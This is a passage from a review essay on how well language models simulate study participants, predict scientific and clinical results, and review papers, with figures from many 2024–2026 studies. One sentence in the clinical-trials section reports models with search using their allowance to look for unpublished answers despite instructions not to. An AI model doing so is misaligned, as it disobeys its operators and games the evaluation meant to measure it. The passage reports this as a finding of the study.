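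Hullman and colleagues accept simulation when researchers combine it with data from real people. Suppose 500 people give $20 on average, and the model predicts an average of $26 for them and $25 for 50,000 similar people. The model's prediction for the 500 people is $6 too high, but the researcher uses only the $1 difference between the two predictions. That difference suggests that the 500 people are slightly more generous than the wider population, so the researcher lowers the population estimate from $20 to $19. If the model is poor, a weighting factor shrinks this adjustment towards zero.

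Adding simulated data to human data has so far brought modest gains. In one case, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones helped as much as adding at most 1,275 more real decisions. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) also find simulated participants unreliable as substitutes for people and recommend using model predictions alongside human data. They work out when this makes estimates more precise and how to split a budget between predictions and human data.

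Supporters answer that the method is young. The researcher Jacy Anthis argues in *Social science moves in silico*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that even rough methods have given promising results and that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Vivalt's results give this some support, though they come from direct forecasts rather than simulated people. The human results used to score the models are also often unreliable. About half of SCORE's claims didn't replicate, so a model that fails to reproduce a published effect may be right.

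Much of the validity debate matters less when researchers use predictions to choose which experiments to run, because the experiments will then test those predictions. Hullman and colleagues agree that this use is less risky, but they point out that most ideas in exploratory research are wrong and most real effects are small, so even slight biases will send researchers after many false leads.

Researchers test the ideas that the model wrongly favours, but they won't notice when it wrongly rejects an idea unless they also run some of the rejected experiments. Josef Brüderl, a Munich sociologist quoted in taz, fears a feedback loop in which simulated results enter the data used to produce the next simulations. Hullman and colleagues also warn that researchers may drift towards questions that models can simulate easily, such as reactions to written messages, and away from questions that depend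 on tone of voice or on events outside the researcher's control.

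## Predicting the results of experiments in the life and physical sciences

Two tests of how well language models predict laboratory results seem to contradict each other. In the earlier test, models were 18 percentage points more accurate than neuroscientists. In the later one, models and scientists were both wrong about 80% of the time, and the models couldn't tell which of their answers were likely to be right. The tests differ in what the model reads and in what counts as an answer, and judging a research proposal is much more like the later test.

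### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases" throughout. The altered version had to be wrong but coherent. Human experts saw both versions and tried to pick the real one.

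Luo and colleagues measured how improbable each version was according to the model, rather than asking it a question. A language model gives every token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a three-token text with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, however small the difference. Suppose two versions of a 250-token abstract differ in one word, and the model gives the real word a probability of 30% and the false one 10%. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the real version's perplexity is only about 0.4% lower, but it still counts as the model's choice. The model reads each version separately, so the order of presentation can't affect the result.

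The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and each scored above the 171 experts' average of 63.4%. The experts had about ten years of experience on average, and those who rated their expertise on a question highest were right 66.2% of the time. These figures are for individuals, but each question received about five expert answers. If the experts' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 74% of the time, still less than the models' average.

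Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when they showed the models only the sentences containing the altered results, and that it fell when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using the rest of the abstract, not just the wording of the result.

### Whether the models had read the abstracts

A model that had memorised the real abstracts would predict their wording better than the wording of the altered ones. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the same text. If a passage is hard to compress but has low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

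This check can't show whether a particular abstract was in a model's training data. For some of the models, Luo and colleagues knew which scientific papers were in the training data, and those papers scored about the same as papers that were not. They suggest that a model trained on a paper once absorbs it as part of a general pattern, without memorising it.

Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier ones were more likely to have circulated as drafts before the models' training ended. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and every BrainBench abstract, and it still beat the experts.

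Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. Its accuracy rose by 3%, or about six of the 200 questions. They call the improvement significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexity of the real abstracts (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text) before and after training. Training on neuroscience papers will lower the perplexity of any neuroscience abstract, including the altered ones, so the test doesn't show that the model got better at telling real abstracts from altered ones.

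### Predicting from the experimental setup

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict experimental results without seeing a finished abstract. The model reads how the researchers set up an experiment and what they measured, then predicts the outcome. The 405 questions come from papers published after 31 March 2025, half in biology and a quarter each in chemistry and physics. Writing and checking them took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about 18 hours per question.

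About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. One is about a comparison of two capuchin monkey species, and the correct option is that white-faced capuchins were less tolerant of each other and worse at solving puzzles. Another 32% need an answer in words, which a model grades against instructions written by experts. The remaining 28% need a number within an accepted range. One is about how much a drug improved the tissue score of injured rat tendons, and any answer from 4 to 6 points is correct.

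The 15 models scored between about 14% and 26%, and the experts scored 20%. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would give a score of 10% to 13%, so the weakest models did little better than chance.

The best model without extra help, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 25.3%. Most of its lead over the experts came from chemistry, where it scored 26.1% and they scored 8.8%. In biology the two were within two points, and in physics they tied. The experts gave only one answer per question, so their 20% score has a standard error of about two points. They may also have been poorly matched to the questions. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to questions by specialism, but the fields they list for the people assigned to particle physics include zoology.

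The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so stronger ones may do better now. Contamination could also have raised some scores. The study's March 2025 cutoff was meant to fall after the models' training data ended, but according to *CT Open* (2026), a test of clinical trial prediction, Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge cutoff is 31 August 2025, so it may have read some of the papers.

### Background knowledge

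Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models relevant facts that experts had selected, such as findings from earlier studies. In another condition, the models wrote their own background notes before answering.

| | Setup only | With experts' background | With the model's own background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 26.9% | 19.2% |
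| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 19.0% |
| o3-mini | 19.8% | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Human experts | 20.3% | 21.0% | – |

Background information from the experts improved every model's accuracy, by about three points on average. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models' own notes usually lower accuracy. The notes hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini but helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

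The models could already state most of the supplied facts. When Sehwag and colleagues removed those facts, nearly all the models did worse than with the full background. So the models often failed to use relevant facts they could state unless the prompt included them. The people who selected the facts knew how each experiment had turned out and may have favoured facts that pointed to the right answer, which no one could do for a new proposal.

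### Knowing which predictions to trust

Models and experts differed most in how well they judged their own predictions. Both groups rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The models' stated confidence was no more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 4.7 out of 5, but its accuracy was 17%.

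An expert who is wrong most of the time is still useful if they can recognise which experiments are predictable, because a laboratory could skip or postpone those and run the rest. If a model is right 20% of the time at every confidence level, its confidence doesn't help the laboratory choose which experiments to skip.

The experts gave the top rating of 5 to at most a fifth of the questions, assuming they were right on 80% of those and on at least 5% of the others. A larger share would have raised their overall accuracy above 20%.

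Some of the experts' success may also come from looking things up, while the models had no web access. Sehwag and colleagues print one expert's answer to a question about gold nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator. The expert recalled that an earlier phase of the same experiment had measured a ratio of about 0.4, predicted 0.4 again and called the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. The answer cites specific figure numbers from earlier papers, so the expert probably had those papers at hand.

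The models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible to predict. They therefore had some ability to predict the easier outcomes but couldn't identify which outcomes those were. A researcher could decide which questions are predictable and consult the model only on those.

### Why the two tests disagree

Experts also scored very differently on the two tests, with 63% on BrainBench and 20% on SciPredict. The gap in the models' scores therefore comes largely from the tests and not from a change in the models.

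Accuracy depends partly on the form of the answer, since choosing between two texts is easier than producing a result. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by removing the options from their multiple-choice questions and asking for an answer in words. Accuracy on the same experiments fell for nearly every family of models.

SciPredict's questions must also be harder for reasons other than the number of options. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score means it got at most 63% of the multiple-choice questions right, and that assumes it got every other kind of question wrong. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. By the same reasoning, the BrainBench models, which scored 81%, knew about 63% of the answers. Many SciPredict questions ask for details, such as the exact drift of an optical device in decibels, while BrainBench's questions are about the main finding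 of each paper.

A finished abstract may also give away its result. For example, an abstract might begin by saying that sleep loss harms memory and that the role of a certain brain region is unclear. The researchers wrote this after seeing their data, and they would probably have emphasised a different region if this one had turned out not to matter, so a careful reader can infer the result. Accuracy dropped when Luo and colleagues removed the surrounding text, which could be because models had been reasoning from the methods or because they had been picking up hints like this. A proposal is written before the experiment, so it can only reflect what the researchers hope to find, and a judge has less to go on.

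The evidence on confidence probably conflicts for a similar reason. On BrainBench, Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two versions, and accuracy rose with it. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence on a five-point scale. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a model in words can give worse answers than reading its probabilities directly, and in their tests the models trained for conversation did worse than the versions without that training. But stated uncertainty can be useful. In Vivalt's study, the ranges that most models gave for economics trials were about as wide as they should have been. Nobody has measured both kinds of confidence on the same laboratory questions.

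### Which genes respond to a drug

Neither test compares the models with a simple statistical rule. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a common question in drug research. The question is whether a particular drug will change the activity of a particular gene in a cell. The data came from cells from melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Methods could draw on known results for 50 drugs and had to predict the effects of 265 others, across 74,642 drug-gene pairs. The gene responded in 29.0% of the pairs.

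Language models predicted far too often that a gene would respond to a drug. Mistral-7B did so for 92.1% of the drug-gene pairs it answered. Yuan and colleagues think this happens because a model can nearly always find some biological connection between a drug and a gene, and then treats it as evidence that the gene will respond. This matters for judging research ideas too, because a proposal usually comes with a plausible story about why it should work.

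For every new drug, the simple rule uses the share of the 50 known drugs that the gene responded to as its prediction. Yuan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random drug-gene pair in which the gene responded than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The rule scored about 0.99, because some genes respond to nearly every drug and others to almost none. GPT-5.4 mini, using a standard prompt, scored 0.666.

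But a researcher who wants to affect a certain gene needs to know which drug to try, and the rule gives every drug the same score. Yuan and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC separately for each gene and averaged the results. They repeated the test on leukaemia cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time, using questions from *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025). Methods could use 1,564 known experiments in the same kind of cell.

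| Method | Drugs, all pairs | Drugs, within each gene | Suppressed genes, within each gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the gene responded before | about 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Language model, standard prompt | 0.666 | 0.492 | 0.485 |
| Language model, shown results of similar experiments | 0.980 | 0.556 | 0.607 |
| Vote among similar experiments, no language model | 0.989 | 0.574 | 0.711 |

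With a standard prompt, GPT-5.4 mini did no better than guessing at predicting which drugs would affect a given gene, and Qwen3.5-9B did no better at predicting which genes would affect it when suppressed. Two neural networks built for this kind of prediction also scored close to 0.5, so the failure isn't limited to language models.

The last two rows come from a method that uses a database of biological relationships to find drugs or genes similar to the one in question. It then checks whether each of them affected the target gene. In the vote, more similar experiments count for more. When Yuan and colleagues gave the language models the same evidence, the models' predictions improved a great deal. But on this measure they still did worse than the vote alone, even though their prompt included the vote's score, which Qwen3.5-9B could have copied to get 0.711. Records of past experiments similarly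 helped models predict machine-learning results.

All the models in this study are small or medium-sized, and a frontier model might do better. The scoring also penalizes unanswered questions. Even so, a model that scores well over all pairs may have learned only which genes are generally active. GPT-4's predictions of social experiments were likewise weaker in the megastudies, where the interventions shared a goal.

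### Clinical trials

Trials in patients cost far more than experiments on cells, so predicting their results would be more valuable. To keep models from looking up the answers, *CT Open* uses trials whose results were not public before a cutoff date, which is 31 January 2025 for one set of trials and 31 August 2025 for another. Claude Opus 4.5 could have seen results from the earlier set in training, but probably not from the later one. On the later set, it did worse on four measures than o3-mini and GPT-5, which are both older. *CT Open* presents the contrast between the sets as a sign that knowledge from training can raise scores on older trials, but the sets contain different trials, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

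Giving models the reported outcomes of similar past trials modestly improved their predictions on some types of question. Models that could search used much of their search allowance looking for the unpublished results, despite instructions not to. If the test had been screened less carefully, they might have found some of them.

General-purpose models did badly in *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) when they predicted from trial plans whether each trial was completed or stopped early. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on completed trials and on stopped ones, was between 50% and 55%. Always answering "completed" would score 50%. The models could understand the plans fairly well, since o3-mini correctly identified a trial's treatment groups 85.9% of the time. But trials often stop because too few patients enrol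 or the money runs out, and plans contain little information about either.

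## Reviewing finished papers

A reviewer of a finished paper can see the results instead of having to predict them, and only has to decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the work matters. There are also more human judgments to compare a model's against, because ICLR publishes the reviews, ratings and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers.

### What a reviewing model receives and returns

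A reviewing model receives the paper, instructions and a rating scale. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) based its instructions on ICLR's advice to reviewers, which is to consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the work adds useful knowledge. Each model returned a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, a rating and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The rating had to be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 means just above it.

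In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to rate each paper from 1 to 10 and to score its soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4. The models read only the text up to the references, so they couldn't inspect plots or check proofs in an appendix. The researchers counted a paper as accepted if its rating was above 4.5.

A model can agree with human reviewers by giving similar ratings, by rating accepted papers above rejected ones, or by naming the same weaknesses. A model that does well at one of these may do poorly at the others.

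### Accepted papers and the best papers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, once per paper and without web access. The conference had accepted 100 of these papers as talks ("orals") and 100 as posters, and had rejected the other 100. The three groups covered similar topics. Across the whole conference, only 224 of 13,718 submissions were orals. The models' training data ended before the submission period.

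| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated orals reliably higher than posters. The human ratings differed clearly between rejected papers, posters and orals.

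The comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. Their score is an average over several people, which cancels some noise and allows values between the steps of the scale, while each model gave a single rating in steps of two. Their ratings also helped the conference choose the orals, so they were bound to differ between orals and other papers. The choice of orals is unreliable, since the two committees at NeurIPS 2021 agreed on only three of the papers they singled out. Still, these results give no evidence that a model can pick the best few papers out of a good set.

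AUROC, which Yuan and colleagues used for genes, is here the chance that a random accepted paper gets a higher rating than a random rejected one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three accepted papers 8, 6 and 4, and two rejected papers 6 and 4. There are six ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one. The accepted paper is rated higher in three pairs, the same in two and lower in one, so the AUROC is (3 + 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.67. A judge that gives every paper the same rating scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

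Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez use a significance test that counts the same pairs, so its results can be converted into AUROC. However, their test statistics and significance levels are consistent with each other only if the test compared 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, half as many of each as they report. If it did, the AUROC is 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.92 for the average human rating.

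### Closer to human scores than humans are

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a larger sample of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 research areas. They measured how close a reviewer's score comes to the other reviewers' scores. They set one human reviewer aside and averaged the rest, then put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted the gap between the reviewer's score and that average from 1, so perfect agreement is 1.

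The held-out human scored 0.835 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, GPT-5.5 scored 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.791. Sonnet therefore came closer to the human average than the held-out human did. Yet its AUROC for predicting acceptance was only 0.71. If its scores for accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible cutoff would classify about 65% of these papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

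These results are compatible because a judge can do well on the closeness measure by giving scores near the middle. In the example below, the first two papers deserve rejection and the last two deserve acceptance. One judge gives every paper a 5, and the other is a human with strong opinions.

| Paper | Other reviewers' average | Judge who always says 5 | Opinionated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
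| B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Average gap | | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Closeness on a 0–10 scale | | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When judges are scored by how close their ratings are to the average, one that gives every paper a 5 regardless of quality can score higher than an opinionated reviewer who ranks the papers perfectly.

A judge that gives every paper the same score can easily come closer than a real reviewer. The constant judge's errors come from differences in quality between papers and the reviewer's from personal noise, so the constant judge has the smaller squared error whenever less than half of the variation in ratings reflects differences between papers. That share was about a third in the journal studies that Bornmann and colleagues pooled. It is probably somewhat larger in this sample, where half the papers were accepted.

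Sonnet's average rating for these papers was 4.7, close to the middle of the human ratings in the table from Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, which probably explains much of its lead. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.6, further from most human ratings. Sonnet doesn't give every paper the same rating, though, since that would produce an AUROC of 0.5.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also converted the ratings into probabilities of acceptance and averaged the squared errors. Predicting 50% for every paper gives an error of 0.250. Sonnet's error was 0.215, Gemini's 0.238 and GPT-5.5's 0.243, so by this measure GPT-5.5's ratings contained almost no usable information about the decision.

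### When scores bunch together

Model reviewers tend to use only a small part of the scale, which is called score compression. None of the three models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested gave a 0 or a 10, though humans gave both. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026), GPT-4o gave finance papers an average of 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4.

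Models also use different parts of the rating scale. For the same 504 ICLR papers, Qwen3 VL's average rating was 8.0 out of 10 and GPT-5.5's was 3.6. With a cutoff of 4.5, Qwen3 VL would accept nearly all of the papers, although the conference rejected half of them. A model's raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's scores for papers with known outcomes.

Compressed scores can still rank papers usefully. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a commercial system that scores manuscripts from 0 to 100 to flag weak ones for a closer look. He founded and runs AIPR, but he released the data and fixed his hypotheses before comparing any score with an outcome. The system uses a general model, in this test GPT-5.4-mini, with long instructions and no training on reviews. It scored 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of which had been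 rejected.

| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 59 | 90% | 3% |
| 64–66 | 52 | 77% | 4% |
| 67–69 | 56 | 45% | 16% |
| 70–71 | 49 | 35% | 18% |
| 72–81 | 84 | 18% | 33% |

The AUROC was 0.82, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating. On 100 of the papers, the stronger GPT-5.4 reached 0.87 and 0.60. The rejection rate fell sharply over a narrow range of scores, from about three quarters for papers that scored 65 to about a third for those that scored 70.

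Georgantas had planned to test a cutoff of 60, but the GPT-5.4 version scored almost every paper above 60. Balanced accuracy at that cutoff was 51%, barely better than guessing. The conference had rejected every paper in the lowest fifth of scores, which ended at 70, though that was only 15 papers.

The table overstates how useful a low score would be to an editor, because only half of the papers in the sample were rejected. At the conference's real acceptance rate of 27.4%, Georgantas estimates that 95.7% of papers in the lowest-scoring fifth would be rejected ones, compared with 72.6% of papers picked at random.

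AIPR does little better at the top of the scale than the models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested. The bands in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.58 for telling orals from posters, less than two standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Georgantas claims only that AIPR can flag weak papers.

He also gave GPT-5.4 a one-paragraph prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 100 and a brief reason. On the same 100 papers, its AUROC was 0.80 and the full system's was 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance. The other study's statistics imply an AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-5.4, so the model seems to perform about this well even with quite different instructions.

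He concludes that such tools are limited by their reliability, not by the model's judgement. When he graded ten papers repeatedly, AIPR's scores varied by 0.7 points and the short prompt's by 2.8. But a grader that squeezes its scores into a quarter of the range will also vary a quarter as much between runs, without being more reliable, so run-to-run variation should be compared with the spread between papers. AIPR's scores with GPT-5.4 ranged from 58 to 83, so a variation of 0.7 is small by that standard too.

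### Which weaknesses models notice

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses in the human and model reviews into 14 themes. Both kinds of review often raised concerns about theory, generalisation and small-scale experiments. But the models complained more often that a paper had too few comparisons with baselines, and the humans more often that it ignored how much computing a method needs. This may be because a model can ask for more baselines in almost any paper, while judging whether a method needs too much computing to be practical requires some idea of how people would use it. The study can't show whether this is the reason.

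Human reviews are an imperfect standard for finding errors. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 600 papers from three conferences with reviews by five systems built to review papers. The study pooled the flaws that humans and systems reported, used a model to discard invalid ones, and calculated the share of the remaining critical flaws that each reviewer had found. Humans found 31% on average, while the systems DeepReview and CycleReviewer found 35% and 22%. The study also measured the use of evidence, the accuracy of claims about novelty and how constructive the comments were, and no system matched the humans on every measure.

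These percentages are only relative, because a flaw that nobody reported doesn't count as missed. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which flaws were real, so some of them may be plausible complaints that an expert would reject.

Other evidence also suggests that models are better at spotting errors than at judging merit. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a language model found about half of the errors planted in short papers but, when asked to pick the better of two abstracts, chose the wrong one more often than not. They also cite a pilot at AAAI, another large AI conference, where authors and committee members rated model reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. The model reviews gave no scores or recommendations.

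Lu and colleagues tested the same contrast in finance. Finance journals keep their reviews secret, so the researchers used publication as the reference label. They had GPT-4o referee papers from the American Finance Association's 2024 meeting and from six programme meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research. They then checked 276 papers and found that only 18 had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years.

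After accounting for the authors' schools, publication records and editorial positions, a paper that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher (2.4 points out of 100) was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, a 44% increase over the average of 6.5%. GPT-4o probably wasn't recalling the outcomes, because every publication came after its knowledge cutoff. When given a paper's title and authors, its response for 90% of the papers was that it didn't know the outcome.

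Lu and colleagues also asked for separate scores on four qualities. The table shows how much the odds of publication multiply when each score rises by one standard deviation, with 1 meaning no relation. The 95% ranges are calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Quality scored | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 (1.0–3.9) | 2.0 (1.1–3.5) |
| Exposition (clarity of writing) | 1.9 (1.2–3.2) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
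| Originality | 0.9 (0.6–1.4) | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) |
| Significance | 0.9 (0.5–1.4) | 1.5 (0.8–2.6) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. The results support this, especially for originality, but 18 published papers are too few to be sure. For GPT-5, the ranges for correctness and significance overlap almost completely, so the newer model may have some ability to judge importance that the study is too small to detect. A conference had also already selected these papers, which narrows the differences in importance between them.

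Telling GPT-4o what to look for didn't help. Lu and colleagues had it read a guide for referees, which stresses that most submissions are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. Its originality and significance scores still didn't predict publication, and its overall and exposition scores no longer did. Those last two links are fragile, since one change of prompt erased them, and the estimates for correctness and exposition rest on the same 18 papers. The same design on 41 accounting papers gave a similar pattern, but only five of those were published in a leading journal.

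Georgantas's results for machine learning partly agree. Of the four qualities he analysed, rigour and applicability were the best at separating accepted from rejected papers and novelty was the worst, though the differences were small. AIPR's worst errors were high scores for weak papers, most of which had been rejected for a limited contribution or for a flaw that it couldn't have found without running an experiment or rederiving a proof.

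### Confident writing

A reviewer's opinion of a paper should not depend on its tone. To test whether tone affects models' reviews, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version and a cautious version of each of their 504 ICLR papers. They told it to keep every claim, number and citation. For example, the confident version of one paper says that a rewriting process "systematically induces" certain features, while the cautious version says that it "should plausibly induce" them. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

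| Reviewing model | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

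All six models preferred the confident version, except on papers where the two versions tied. Sonnet, whose scores were closest to the human ones, rated the confident version about 0.4 points out of 10 higher on average. That is a little less than its scores typically vary when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. But many papers sit near the cutoff, so this difference changed Sonnet's decision in favour of the confident version on one paper in five. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL hardly changed any decisions, because they rated nearly everything far above the cutoff.

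The effect appears to come mostly from models giving lower scores to cautious writing. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they retested gave lower scores. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly lowered only Sonnet's scores, and adding them to the cautious versions lowered scores further. Sonnet also rated the original papers slightly higher than the confident versions (4.7 against 4.6), so making a plainly written paper sound more confident would not have raised its score from Sonnet.

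All six models gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness and evidence, even though every experiment and number was supposed to stay the same. A reviewer might reasonably think less of a paper whose authors seem to doubt their own results, since "the method appears to improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy". But the evidence hadn't changed. The researchers' automatic check of factual consistency scored the cautious versions lowest (0.895, against 0.965 for the confident ones), though most of that gap closed when they removed hedging and emphatic words from the comparison.

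If confident wording alone raises a model's soundness score, GPT-4o's correctness scores in the finance results may partly measure how confident a paper sounds. No humans reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether people would be less easily swayed. Authors can also deliberately write text that sways a model reviewer.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues made a second pair of versions, which imitated native and non-native English without adding grammatical errors. Four of the six models scored the native-sounding versions slightly higher for clarity, but their overall ratings didn't change significantly. To check that the test could detect a preference, the researchers told the reviewing models to give style substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then rated the native-sounding version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native-sounding one.

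### When human reviewers use models

Many reviewers already use language models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*. After language models became widely available, reviews became longer and more fluent, with more space given to summaries and clarity and less to originality and replicability. Reviews that showed signs of model assistance differed from the others in much the same way. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier study of ICLR 2024 found that reviews written with a model's help tended to give higher scores.

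Comparisons like these can't show what effect the models had, because reviewers who use a model may be busier, less expert or more generous to begin with. Measuring that effect requires randomly assigning reviewers to different rules on model use.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied two policies on language model use in peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions that year. One policy banned any use of them in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

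The first of the experiment's two parts used 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left the other 15,191 under limited use. Reviewers under the ban could still be assigned to papers in the limited-use group, which makes the two groups more alike.

| Outcome | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
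| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are reliable. Reviews under limited use were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. Kim and colleagues found that adjusting for length halved this advantage, and earlier research has shown that people rate a review higher when useless text is added to it.

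The second part randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on the 940 papers that had both. The limited-use reviews were 199 characters longer, but scores, confidence and quality were practically identical.

Both parts measure the effect of a rule that many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under limited use admitted at least one forbidden use. In a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers, Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 48.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under limited use. Such programs make mistakes, but the difference suggests that the policy changed the behaviour of only about 13 reviewers in 100.

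Any effect on the reviewers whose behaviour changed would be about eight times smaller in the average over all reviewers. The uncertainty range for the difference in scores extends to 0.07 points in either direction. If the other reviewers behaved the same under both policies, the experiment could have missed an effect of about half a point, on a six-point scale, among those whose behaviour changed. The near-zero results are good evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly matters for decisions, but much weaker evidence that using a model doesn't affect a reviewer's judgement.

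Models can also advise reviewers instead of writing reviews for them. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, which Thakkar and colleagues published in 2026. Some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those reviewers revised what they had written. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which reviews had been revised found them more informative. In later surveys and interviews, the reviewers valued the efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

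## Training models on publication and citation records

When a journal accepts an article or a scientist cites a paper, someone has judged that the work was worth publishing or using. Two research groups have trained models on large collections of these judgments. One used records of which journals published social-science articles, and the other used citation counts.

### Learning from journal tiers

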